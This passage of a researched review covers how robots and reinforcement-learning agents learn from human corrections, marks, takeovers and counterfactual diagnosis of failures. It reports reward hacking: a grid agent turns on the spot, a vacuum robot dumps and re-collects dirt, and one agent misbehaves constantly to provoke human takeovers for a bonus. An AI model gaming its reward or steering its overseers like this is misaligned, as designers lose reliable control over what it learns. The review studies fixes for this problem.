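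The explanation reduces the number of marks needed. For instance, if a user marks a car that swerves between lanes and points to its sideways position, the variations keep the swerving but change the speeds and the surrounding traffic. The network can then learn that the swerving was the problem, whatever the other cars were doing.

The simplest test was a five-by-five grid in which the agent had to reach a goal. The reward was +1 for reaching it, −1 for each step forward and 0 for turning. Walking four steps to the goal therefore earned −3, while turning on the spot earned 0, so the agent turned until the episode ended. If the user has marked this behaviour three times and λ is 0.1, each further turn reduces the agent's reward by about 0.3. After ten such turns its total is about −3, the same as for walking to the goal.

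| Task | Missing from the original reward | Behaviour marked | Average number of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Penalty for turning | Four turns in a row | 3 |
| Highway driving | Penalty for changing lanes | More than two lane changes in five steps | 123.3 |
| Stock management | Cost of deliveries | More than five orders in a week | 4.3 |

With a suitable λ, the agents in the grid and stock tasks performed about as well as agents trained on the correct reward. On the highway, total reward barely differed between good and bad drivers, so Gajcin and colleagues compared the number of lane changes, which also fell to the level of an agent trained on the correct reward. The highway task needed far more marks because a car can change lanes too often in many different situations.

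All the feedback came from a program that applied a fixed definition of bad behaviour. A person would overlook some cases and might change their mind about others. They would also have to do more work than the number of marks suggests. With ten episodes at each of 50 checkpoints, a user of the grid or highway system would have to review 500 episodes, even if they marked only three stretches. The human overseer in the Atari experiment likewise spent most of the time watching harmless behaviour.

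Some of the remaining choices require expertise. The explanation in the stock task was a formal rule that counted orders, which is close to writing part of a reward function. Someone also has to choose λ. On the highway, values of 0.5 and 1 were too weak and 2 worked, while in the grid world 0.2 worked less well than 0.1, probably because the higher value penalised good actions too. Gajcin and colleagues could compare each setting with an agent trained on the correct reward, which someone who needs ITERS would not have.

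### Choosing the better of two runs

Pushing an arm and marking an episode both express a comparison. The person prefers the corrected path to the planned one, or almost anything to the marked behaviour. The standard method for learning a reward from comparisons comes from Christiano and colleagues (2017), and it became the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers also use to train language models. A person looks at two trajectories, A and B, and chooses the better one. The method assumes that the probability of choosing A is

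P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[R(A) − R(B)])

If A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a person chooses A is 0.5. If A's reward is 2 points higher, the probability is about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward function to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, and the agent then learns from the resulting reward.

The vacuum robot earned 50 points for dumping and re-collecting dirt and 10 for cleaning the room once. Under that reward, the probability that a person prefers the clean run is almost zero. When people choose it anyway, the gap between the predicted and actual choices is large, so training changes the reward sharply.

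The same formula gives almost exactly the update for a pushed arm. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one training step on the comparison between the corrected path and the plan is

θ_new = θ̂ + α(1 − P)[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

where P is the probability the current reward gives to the person's choice. Only the factor 1 − P is new. In the mug example, P starts at 0.45, so the step is 55% as large as before, and it shrinks as the reward comes to agree with the person.

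Comparing runs requires no knowledge of rewards, but learning a whole reward function from comparisons takes a great many of them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill therefore keep the designer's reward and learn only a correction to add to it in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). Their method compares runs by the current agent with runs by a *reference policy*, which doesn't have to be very good. For the vacuum robot, this could be a simple program that cleans once and stops.

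If a person prefers the simple program's run, training could either raise the reward for that run or lower the reward for dumping. The method is biased towards lowering rewards, on the assumption that loopholes usually come from rewarding something too generously. It is also biased against changing the reward for runs that the original reward already ranked correctly. Both biases weaken as training continues, in case the assumption is wrong.

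Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems with known loopholes. In one, a reward for average speed led automated cars to block a motorway on-ramp. The method matched or beat every alternative on all four problems, generally with fewer comparisons. But on an insulin-dosing task, performance eventually declined when an agent trained on the repaired reward for much longer. The comparisons also came from a program that knew the true reward, because that many expert judgements would have cost too much.

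### Helping people give better corrections

Several projects from 2026 try to help robots learn more from each human correction. In Merker, Walker and Bobu's *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations. For example, if someone always keeps a coffee cup upright but carries it past a laptop at very different distances, they may not care how close it gets to the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot says which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

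Merker and colleagues tested this on a real arm with 12 people who had moderate experience with robots. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations raised the learned reward's score by an average of 0.021 on a 0-to-1 scale. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed participants how it currently behaved. The changes were small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. Still, seeing the robot's mistake did not help people correct it, even though they had been told everything that mattered in the task.

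*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a second paper by the same researchers, replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons between two runs that differ in the uncertain feature. In simulation, this improved on the standard way of choosing comparisons by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, choosing questions this way improved the learned reward, and so did telling people what to look for.

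Most of these user studies gave participants a goal so that the researchers could check the result. For example, Bajcsy and Bobu showed people the desired path. *CRED* (2026) had 25 people compare robot trajectories and told them that crossing grass might waste energy. People may find it harder to convey a preference of their own, especially if they form it only while watching the robot.

The timing of a correction is informative too. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Some comparisons set the corrected path against the planned one, as before. Others used moments from the seconds before the correction, assuming that the person liked each moment less than the one before. The first kind was better for working out the person's goal, and the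 second was better for predicting when the person would step in. A model that used both kinds did well at both tasks, including for people whose corrections it had not trained on. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the model to change how a robot behaves.

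## Taking over from a robot, and how real people do it

Taking over from a robot gives it evidence about what to value, as pushing its arm or marking a bad episode does, but also gives it an example of what to do in a situation it was handling badly.

### Why copying a person is not enough

The simplest way to teach by example is *behavioural cloning*. A person does the task, and a policy learns to choose the action the person took in each recorded state. The recordings cover only the states a competent person reaches. If the robot drifts slightly off course, it reaches a state that isn't in the recordings, where it is more likely to make a mistake and drift further.

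According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), if a policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. Suppose ε is 0.001 and the task takes 100 steps. If one mistake didn't make others more likely, the robot would average 0.1 mistakes. If it never recovers from its first mistake, every later step is wrong too, and the average rises to about 5, or about 19 in a task of 200 steps.

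Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples where the robot goes wrong. The robot runs its own policy, and an expert says what they would have done in each state it reached. The robot then retrains on all the examples so far. After enough rounds, mistakes grow only in proportion to T, provided the expert can recover quickly from the robot's errors.

DAgger is awkward for human experts. In one version, the person turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. In another, a weighted coin toss determines at every moment whether the person or the policy controls the car. People steer by feeling how the car responds, so both versions can make their examples worse. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) therefore let the driver take control when the car seems to be getting into danger and keep it until the car is safe again. Only the steps under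 human control become new training examples.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with stationary cars to steer around, in simulation and with a real car avoiding simulated obstacles. On the real car, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that this was too little driving for firm conclusions. They also say their method is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react quickly.

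### Learning from the decision to step in

HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy the human's corrections, including poor ones. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting that close.

RLIF uses takeovers as the reward signal for reinforcement learning. The action just before a takeover gets −1, and every other action gets 0. The penalty also lowers the value of the actions that led up to the takeover, so the car can learn to slow down earlier. RLIF needs no task reward, unlike the Atari agent, which was penalized when its overseer blocked an action but also had the game's score.

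RLIF does need people to step in at the right times. Luo and colleagues tested this with programs as supervisors. In a test on a simulated two-legged walker, the supervisor could walk only about 20% as well as a good policy. When it stepped in because its own action was clearly better than the walker's, as judged by an accurate estimate of action values, RLIF scored 103, where 100 is the level of a good policy. When it stepped in at random, RLIF scored 19. HG-DAgger, which copied the poor walking, scored 12. When the supervisor decided when to step in using value estimates learned from a very poor walker, RLIF's score fell to 34.

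They also tried RLIF on a real robot arm with an experienced human operator. After 20 minutes, including time spent on resets, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

### Takeovers as practice

The same lead researcher used takeovers differently in HIL-SERL, a system for training real robot arms. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) treat takeovers as experience from which the robot can learn how to get a task reward.

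An operator first moves the arm with a 3D mouse to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A neural network trained to tell them apart then rewards the robot only for completing the task. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, and the operator takes over when it gets stuck or is heading for a position it can't recover from.

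HIL-SERL uses an off-policy learning algorithm that keeps demonstrations and practice experience in separate stores and draws equally from both for each training batch. Takeovers go into both stores, so the robot trains on them more often than on its own attempts. But it doesn't have to copy them, and can switch to a better action if it finds one.

HIL-SERL succeeded in every test trial of every task, including inserting a memory card, assembling an IKEA shelf and threading a timing belt over pulleys. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the timing belt took six. Policies that learned by imitation succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average, although most of them used HG-DAgger with the same number of practice episodes and a similar number of takeovers. HIL-SERL's robots were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6, probably because discounting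 makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

Takeovers were essential for some tasks. When Luo and colleagues replaced them with extra demonstrations, 200 in all, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for fitting a car dashboard. Flipping an object in a pan still worked every time, but that movement is too quick for a person to intervene usefully.

The operator needs some skill. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the robot then overestimates the value of its situation and training can become unstable. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how well HIL-SERL learned. It recommends completing the first three to five episodes for the robot, then letting it explore even after it goes badly wrong, and giving another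 full demonstration only after five failures in a row. The paper says operators can't follow this strictly, and one person supervised all its training runs.

### When people step in

Each of these methods depends on when people take over or on how well they do it. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked both before designing their own method. In a pilot study, eight people who already knew how to teleoperate robots supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control.

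To judge the takeovers, the researchers trained a separate policy for each task until it performed well, then used its value estimates as a measure of progress. The only reward came at the end, so a state d steps from success is worth about γ to the power d. At γ = 0.99, the value is 0.61 when the robot is 50 steps from success and rises to 0.66 when it is 41 steps away.

In the pilot study, people usually took over after the value had levelled off or fallen over several steps. This held for every participant and every task. The robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good as its actions at other times, whereas most earlier simulations assume that people react to a bad action.

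The participants had learned an intervention protocol, and they took over when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If the protocol included looking for slow progress, the finding partly reflects their instructions.

A larger study, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), supports the general point that history matters. It analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people from a university community, who grasped and moved a real robot arm as it put shapes into matching holes. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed paths. A model that used several aspects of the motion so far predicted people's decisions better than one that used only the path's efficiency.

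The two studies disagree on one detail. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved Wang and colleagues' predictions, which suggests that people paid more attention to how the arm was moving, such as whether it was heading straight for the hole. But Wang and colleagues used the distance at each moment, while the pilot study used how much the remaining distance had changed.

People also tend to step in late. Many of Wang and colleagues' participants waited until the robot had almost finished. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a person as stepping in once the accumulated error exceeds their tolerance, which can happen immediately if a single mistake is large enough.

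A more competent robot doesn't necessarily get better-timed corrections. According to Wang and colleagues, those 120 people stepped in earlier when the robot seemed more competent, sometimes needlessly. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), which reports the original study, began with the hypothesis that people would trust a competent robot for too long. Under RLIF, each needless takeover would penalise a good action.

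### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps to success after that action by the number after the best available action. The best possible score is 1, and a score of 2 means the task will take twice as many steps. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91. Takeovers averaged 3.16, even though these participants were used to operating robots.

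About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from success than when they began. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, possibly because someone taking over has to rescue an arm from wherever it got stuck, while a demonstrator starts from a convenient position. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, also treats takeovers as mixed in quality, and cites evidence that a mismatch between the operator and the robot at takeover can make the robot's hand jump.

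People also often had a different solution in mind from the robot's. Someone might grasp a can from the right while the robot was learning to grasp it from the left. Either grasp can work, but a robot that copies one and practises the other may end up mixing them. The action the robot eventually learned generally had a higher estimated value than the person's action in the same state.

This makes the quality scores harder to interpret. The value estimates come from a policy that had learned its own way of doing the task, so they may underrate a grasp it rarely tried. Some corrections may have scored badly only because they were unfamiliar to the policy.

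### A simulated supervisor that behaves more like a person

Testing every new method on people is slow, so researchers usually develop their methods with simulated supervisors. Teegavarapu and colleagues built one that steps in according to recent progress:

P(takeover) = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

Here V is the value of a state, k is the number of steps over which the supervisor judges progress, and δ is the threshold. The probability α is higher than β, and both are strictly between 0 and 1 because people aren't perfectly consistent. The values k = 9 and δ = −0.158 fit the human data best.

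The fitted supervisor responds mainly to setbacks, although the researchers describe the trigger as stalled progress. The threshold is negative, so a robot that stands still, with a change in value of 0, doesn't cross it. To cross it at γ = 0.99, a robot 50 steps from success would have to fall back to about 80 steps from success within nine steps, as it might if it dropped the can.

It predicted takeovers better than two alternatives did, though not very precisely:

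| Simulated supervisor | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Reacts to a bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Steps in at random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

For developing algorithms, it matters more whether simulated supervisors rank learning methods in the same order as real people do. Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. The researchers ranked the methods by final success rate, then repeated the comparison with each simulated supervisor. The progress-based supervisor gave the same ranking as the real users, a rank correlation of 1.0. A random ordering would match one time in 720, but this is a single comparison with four people.

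The methods ranked differently under the other two supervisors. HG-DAgger did better with the one that reacted to bad actions, and HIL-SERL did better with the one that stepped in at random. RLIF's large lead in simulation came with a supervisor that reacted to bad actions, so it may not carry over to real users.

### A bonus for takeovers

If corrections are often poor but usually point in a useful direction, a robot should try them without having to follow them. Q-OIL adds a small bonus to the reward for every step under human control. This makes the robot more likely to explore the actions people showed it, while the task reward determines whether it keeps them.

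Simply adding the bonus to the task reward teaches the robot to provoke help. A *critic*, a neural network that estimates action values, normally learns each estimate from the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Suppose the bonus is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the robot has never completed the task, so its task reward has always been 0. The action taken during the takeover is worth 1, the robot's action just before it is worth 0.9, and the action before that is worth 0.81. Those two earlier actions made the person step in, yet they are worth more than an action that leads to a task reward of 1 ten steps later, which is worth only 0.35.

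In a preliminary experiment for *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023) gave their agent a reward of 1 for every step under human control. The agent learned to misbehave constantly so that people would keep taking over, and it learned nothing useful however much help it received. They dropped the reward and instead trained the critic directly to value the person's action at +1 and the agent's action that it replaced at −1.

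Q-OIL avoids the problem by using two critics. The *task critic* learns from the task reward alone. The *optimistic critic* learns from

task reward + bonus + γ × (value of the next action according to the task critic)

Because the task critic knows nothing about bonuses, a bonus can't spread backwards:

| Action | Value with one critic | Value with two critics |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps before the takeover | 0.81 | 0 |
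| Just before the takeover | 0.9 | 0 |
| During the takeover | 1 | 1 |

The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly. An extra training term with a weight of 0.1 also makes it copy the takeovers to a small extent.

The bonus loses influence as the robot improves. If people control 400 of the first 2,000 steps and none later, 20% of the stored steps carry a bonus after 2,000 steps, but only 4% do after 10,000. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that the bonus eventually disappears from the critic's estimates. But the robot can store a million steps, so in a shorter run it doesn't need to discard the early takeovers, and the bonus is only diluted.

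In simulation, the two-critic version worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the one-critic version performed worse as the bonus grew. In a simple grid task, a robot with one critic got stuck and never reached its goal.

### Results with people and robots

In the experiment with four human supervisors, Q-OIL did best of the six methods and needed fewer takeovers than the competing methods. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the limits of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. Those limits were chosen to keep the sessions short, so the result doesn't contradict HIL-SERL's earlier success.

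The researchers then tested Q-OIL on a real robot arm that had to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. One person supervised all the training. Success rates were 10–50% higher than with other methods, with almost 30% less human effort.

Harder tests used two-armed robots and a vision-language-action model that had already learned from 25 demonstrations. The model stayed frozen while a small second policy learned to adjust its movements. The comparison method was the same but without the bonus.

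| Task | Method | Full task completed | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | No bonus | 0% of 30 trials | 25.2% |
| | Q-OIL | 50% of 30 trials | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | No bonus | 30% of 10 trials | 23.8% |
| | Q-OIL | 70% of 10 trials | 10.7% |

The backpack result is convincing for those two trained policies. The coffee result is much weaker, since it amounts to seven successes against three.

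How much Q-OIL helps depends on how good the supervisor is. In simulation, when the supervisor was perfect, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the worst supervisors. That is encouraging for non-experts, but none of the Q-OIL experiments included any. The pilot study's participants had experience with remote operation, and the researchers limited the controls to three directions of movement and the gripper to make takeovers easier.

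### When the task reward is wrong

Q-OIL helps a robot learn faster what the task reward already favours. It doesn't treat a takeover as evidence that the reward is wrong.

Suppose the bowl is fragile and its owner wants the robot to lower the pen gently, but the classifier rewards any pen in the bowl. With the gripper above the bowl, dropping the pen earns a reward of 1 immediately. Lowering it takes ten more steps, so at γ = 0.99 the same reward is worth 0.90. The owner takes over each time and lowers the pen, which adds the bonus of 0.025 used in most of the experiments. This raises the value of lowering to about 0.93, so the optimistic critic still rates dropping higher, even before the bonus loses influence. The copying term still pulls the policy towards the owner's action, but only weakly. HIL-SERL has the same limitation because it uses the same kind of reward. Someone would have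 to retrain the classifier with dropped pens as examples of failure.

RLIF could learn the owner's preference from the takeovers alone. If the owner steps in whenever the robot is about to drop the pen, the action that led to the takeover gets a reward of −1, while lowering the pen gently gets 0. The owner doesn't have to change a classifier or explain what "gently" means.

But RLIF then depends entirely on the owner's attention. A robot that hovers above the bowl forever also gets 0 unless the owner loses patience and takes over. If the owner gets bored and stops supervising, the robot gets the same signal as if it were doing everything right. Late takeovers also make it harder for the robot to learn which action was at fault. If the real mistake came nine steps before the penalised action, its share of the penalty is still about −0.91 at γ = 0.99, but the harmless actions in between get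 at least as much blame. The robot therefore needs more experience, which may be one reason RLIF learned so little in the short sessions with real users.

Neither Luo and colleagues nor Teegavarapu and colleagues tested a supervisor whose wishes conflicted with a task reward.

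## Helping a user find out why a policy failed

A person can take over from a robot without knowing why it is failing, but preventing the next failure usually requires knowing the cause. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that helps users find the cause and then retrains the policy from a single demonstration.

Their example is a household robot that learned to fetch mugs in a factory, where all the mugs were ceramic or metal. Its new owner asks for a glass mug, and the robot crashes into the coffee table. The owner might well blame the table or the mug's position, when the cause is that the mug is made of glass.

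The right repair also depends on what the owner wants. If any mug will do, the robot should treat glass mugs like ceramic ones. But if the owner wanted a mug and considers the glass one a cup, the material matters and the robot should leave it alone. The factory can't know this in advance, and although the owner does, they probably can't express it as a reward function, which even experts often get wrong.

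### Turning one demonstration into many

The user watches the robot and reports whether it failed. If it did, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene. The system then searches for a small change to the scene that would have made the existing policy act as the user did. For instance, the robot would have fetched the mug if it had been ceramic. Peng and colleagues call this successful run in an altered scene a *counterfactual demonstration*. The user compares it with the failure and says whether the difference, here the mug's material, should affect how the robot does the task.

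If the mug's material shouldn't matter, the system copies the user's demonstration, keeping the actions the same but changing the material in each copy. Enlarging a training set with altered copies of its examples is called *data augmentation*. The system then fine-tunes the policy on the copies, which changes the policy's parameters, so the correction lasts. In the most complex test environment, objects came in 81 colours. If colour is irrelevant there, one demonstration can supply 81 training examples.

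If the material does matter, the system can't make these copies and can learn only from the original demonstration. The method therefore saves the most work when the user's goal is broad.

### Searching for the smallest change

The system describes a scene as a list of objects and their properties, such as colour and shape. It looks for the edited scene that solves this problem:

minimise Σ 1[c′ᵢⱼ ≠ cᵢⱼ], subject to |a′ₜ − aₜ| < ε at every step t

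Here cᵢⱼ is property j of object i in the original scene, and c′ᵢⱼ is the same property in the edited scene. The bracket equals 1 for each property that differs. The user's action at step t is aₜ, the policy's action in the edited scene is a′ₜ, and ε (epsilon) is a small tolerance. The system changes as few properties as possible while making the policy's actions nearly match the user's.

Suppose the owner's glass mug is blue and the coffee table is wooden. The search might produce these results:

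| Edit to the scene | Properties changed | Policy acts as the user did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Table becomes metal | 1 | No |
| Mug becomes ceramic | 1 | Yes |
| Mug becomes ceramic and white | 2 | Yes |

The system would show the user the ceramic mug. The white ceramic mug also works, but it would wrongly suggest that colour played a part.

Peng and colleagues solved the problem by trying the possible edits, but the number of edits grows quickly as more properties change. Their tabletop environment had up to four objects, 29 shapes and 81 colours, which allows 4 × (28 + 80) = 432 ways to change one property and almost 79,000 ways to change two. To shorten the search, they checked whether an object's presence mattered before trying its colours and shapes, and they used inside knowledge of the order in which to check the objects. They acknowledge that such a search may not be practical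 elsewhere.

### What people could work out for themselves

In a pilot study, five people tried to identify the relevant properties in tabletop tasks without seeing counterfactuals. None did better than chance. Two chose too many properties because they couldn't tell what the robot might react to. The other three chose too few. For example, when the task was to put an object on a blue pan, they selected the target's colour but not its shape, because it didn't occur to them that the target could be anything other than a pan.

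The main study had 20 participants, two of whom had worked with machine learning. Each judged 12 failures across three simulated environments: a simple navigation task, a set of rooms with a locked door, and the tabletop. The researchers had caused these failures by changing an object, adding a distracting one or moving something. In all three environments, people identified the cause significantly more accurately with counterfactuals than without them. The improvement was largest on the tabletop, which had by far the most properties to choose from.

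This result is less surprising than it sounds. The system has already found the cause of the failure, and the counterfactual shows the same scene with that cause changed, so the participant mainly has to spot the difference. The paper calls the study between-subject, which would mean different people saw the two conditions, but it describes each participant judging a failure first from the robot's behaviour and then again with the counterfactual. If so, the second answer also benefited from considering the failure a second time.

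The user is needed to judge whether the change *should* matter. Peng and colleagues tested this judgment by giving participants either a broad goal, such as reaching a goal square of any colour, or a narrow one, such as reaching the blue square. When the changed property mattered to the stated goal, participants correctly rejected the counterfactual 79% of the time.

The participants were evidently paying attention to the goal, but 21% is a high error rate for this mistake. If a user who wants the blue square wrongly says that colour is irrelevant, the system will make copies in every colour and train the robot to ignore the colour the user cared about. As in most of the robot-arm studies, the participants were also given a goal rather than choosing their own.

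### Results after fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues compared policies fine-tuned with four kinds of feedback: random guesses about which property to vary, answers from people who had seen only the robot's behaviour, answers from people who had also seen counterfactuals, and perfect answers. They tested each policy on ten tasks drawn from the user's goal. More accurate feedback led to better performance, so the counterfactuals helped here too.

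However, the researchers did not train any policy on an individual participant's answers. They took the proportion of correct answers in each environment, varied the right property that often, and otherwise chose a property at random. Real mistakes are probably less random. An owner who blames the coffee table may go on blaming it after every crash, and the robot would then repeatedly get useless training about tables.

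The fine-tuning tests also covered only irrelevant changes. For changes that matter to the user's goal, the only evidence is the 79% figure, which doesn't show how well the robot would perform after retraining.

### What a real user would have to supply

In the study, an oracle (a perfect demonstrator) gave the demonstrations instead of the participants. This matters because the search requires the policy's actions to match the demonstration at every step, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people supervising a robot often had a different solution in mind from the robot's. If the owner picks up the mug by its rim and the policy always uses the handle, changing the mug's material won't make their actions match. The search could then fail even though the glass caused the policy's failure. Peng and colleagues mention that the system could compare whole trajectories instead, which might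 tolerate more variation.

Demonstrations also take time. *Mulligan* (2026), a method for training real robot arms, uses the same kind of demonstration. The operator resets the scene to the state from which the policy failed and performs the whole task by remote control. (The paper calls this a counterfactual demonstration too, although here the person acts in the original scene.) Each one takes as much of the operator's time as any full demonstration, so operators don't record one after every failure.

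The system can attribute a failure only to properties on its list, just as a robot arm can't learn from a push about a feature it doesn't represent. If the true cause isn't listed, the search may find nothing. Worse, some listed change may happen to restore the right behaviour and give the user a convincing but false explanation. Each property on the list is also either wholly relevant or wholly irrelevant, so a user who will accept blue or green mugs but not red ones can't say so.

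Finally, the system needs an editor that can change one property without changing anything else. That is easy in a simulator, where the mug's colour is a setting. In a real kitchen, the system would have to alter the camera image and then predict what the camera would show as the robot moved.

### Repairing a Super Mario bot

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) gave users more control over the repair by letting them question and correct a bot in a clone of Super Mario Bros. The player pauses the game at the frame where the bot goes wrong and asks why it acted as it did or why it didn't do something else. The system answers by filling in a sentence template with the most relevant features of the situation, the action's safety, and the bot's goal.

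For a "why didn't" question, the system also searches for a change to the situation that would have made the bot take the player's preferred action. For example, the bot would have jumped right if no enemy had been nearby. The search for a mug the robot could have fetched uses the same idea, but it searches images instead of a short list of game variables.

The player corrects the bot by editing the sentence through drop-down menus, choosing which features matter, what action to take and what goal to pursue. The system then trains the bot in a small environment made of matching situations. The bot begins each attempt with the suggested action, then mostly follows its old policy but sometimes acts at random. It acts at random more often after each failure. The chosen goal is the only source of reward. After three successes, the system works out a new policy and writes it into the old one wherever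 the chosen features match. This takes 5 to 30 seconds.

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi tested the system with 13 people who weren't experts in reinforcement learning, although eight came from computer science and all had played the game. They built a level in which the bot failed at three points. At one, it ran into enemies when there were coins overhead, and at another, it jumped in circles forever in front of a trapped enemy.

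Twelve of the 13 participants got the bot through the level, and eight made every change they wanted. Fixing the three bugs took 25 minutes on average. For comparison, the researchers tried to fix the same bugs by changing the reward and training eight new bots, which took three to seven hours each. Two of those bots still had all three bugs, and the other six still ran into enemies under the coins.

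These players repaired a policy themselves, and some taught the bot new habits simply because they liked them, so the study is closer to a real goal change than the mug experiments are. But no group had the menus without the explanations, and players who knew the game well might have fixed the policy without being told why the bot failed.

The system also relied on an expert to design the reward and describe the game in suitable variables. Players who couldn't make all their changes were limited by those variables, or wanted behaviour that spanned more time than the system could represent. Two patches with conflicting goals could interfere with each other in similar situations.

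### Editing pictures of real scenes

Image-editing models have since made it more plausible to assume the editor exists. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) altered images from a real robot's cameras by typing instructions such as "add a person close to the table". They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was to the policy's neural network and used this to predict how often the robot would fail. Across 12 kinds of change and more than 500 real trials, the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another.

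Their results also show that a user's intuition about why a policy failed can be badly wrong. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing unusually close made almost no difference. Someone watching that robot fail would probably have suspected the person first. When the researchers collected extra demonstrations under the three conditions predicted to be worst, the success rate under those conditions rose two- to sevenfold.

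This method examines only images from the start of an episode, so it can't show the user a successful run. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) came closer by letting the policy act inside a video model, which predicts what the cameras would show after each movement. For one policy, predicted and real success rates across four types of change had a correlation of 0.86. The videos also helped to explain failures, such as one where the policy was told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl but reached for a familiar banana.

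The simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. Such an error would be especially harmful in a counterfactual demonstration, since the user might see the robot succeed because of something physically impossible. *Guardian* (2025), which trains a model to detect robot failures, avoided image editing as a way to create examples of failed movements because the results were physically unreliable. In both DeepMind studies, the researchers, not the robot's users, decided which changes to try.

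Better search methods could help with that choice. *RoboMD* (2024) trains a reinforcement-learning agent to look for conditions that make a robot fail, and the agent can also rank conditions it has never tried. Peng and colleagues instead need to find a change that makes a failing robot succeed.

A change that alters the policy's behaviour may still make no sense to a person. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR* (2025) generated arrangements of obstacles that should make a small wheeled robot choose a different action, and tested one by putting a cardboard box in the robot's way. Another arrangement added more obstacles in front of the robot to make it drive forwards, which the researchers themselves found illogical. A user would find it hard to judge whether such a change should affect what the robot does.

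### Finding out what matters to the user and the policy

Other recent systems try to identify what is relevant before the robot fails. In *CIVIL* (2025), people mark the important objects with physical markers and describe what matters while they teach. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to infer the relevant parts of a scene from a demonstration and an instruction. This may spare people from listing everything themselves, which nobody in the pilot study could do reliably.

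In a study by Merker and colleagues, watching the robot make a mistake did not help participants correct it, and they often misidentified the feature it had learned badly. When the robot named the feature, nearly all of them said they focused on it in their next demonstrations. But much of the resulting improvement in the learned reward depended on the algorithm giving extra weight to how those demonstrations treated the named feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting to every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Of the 12 participants, five preferred the explanation, five preferred to watch the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

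Looking inside the policy may also reveal the cause of a failure. *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift* showed users a masked image of what the policy was attending to. With this image, users could tell significantly better than from actions alone whether the agent had misunderstood the goal or didn't know how to reach it.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes MIND, a system that separates a policy's internal activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. MIND names a feature after a known fact if that fact is true almost every time the feature is active. If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. MIND can check whether the "gripper about to close" feature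 became active before the "gripper near bowl" feature.

MIND needs neither a demonstration nor an image editor. With one policy in simulation, it detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. It was less accurate at explaining failures, identifying the right type in 15 of 48 cases for the OpenVLA policy and in 3 of 8 cases on a real robot. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors in simulation to concepts missing from the list, which they still had to write in advance.

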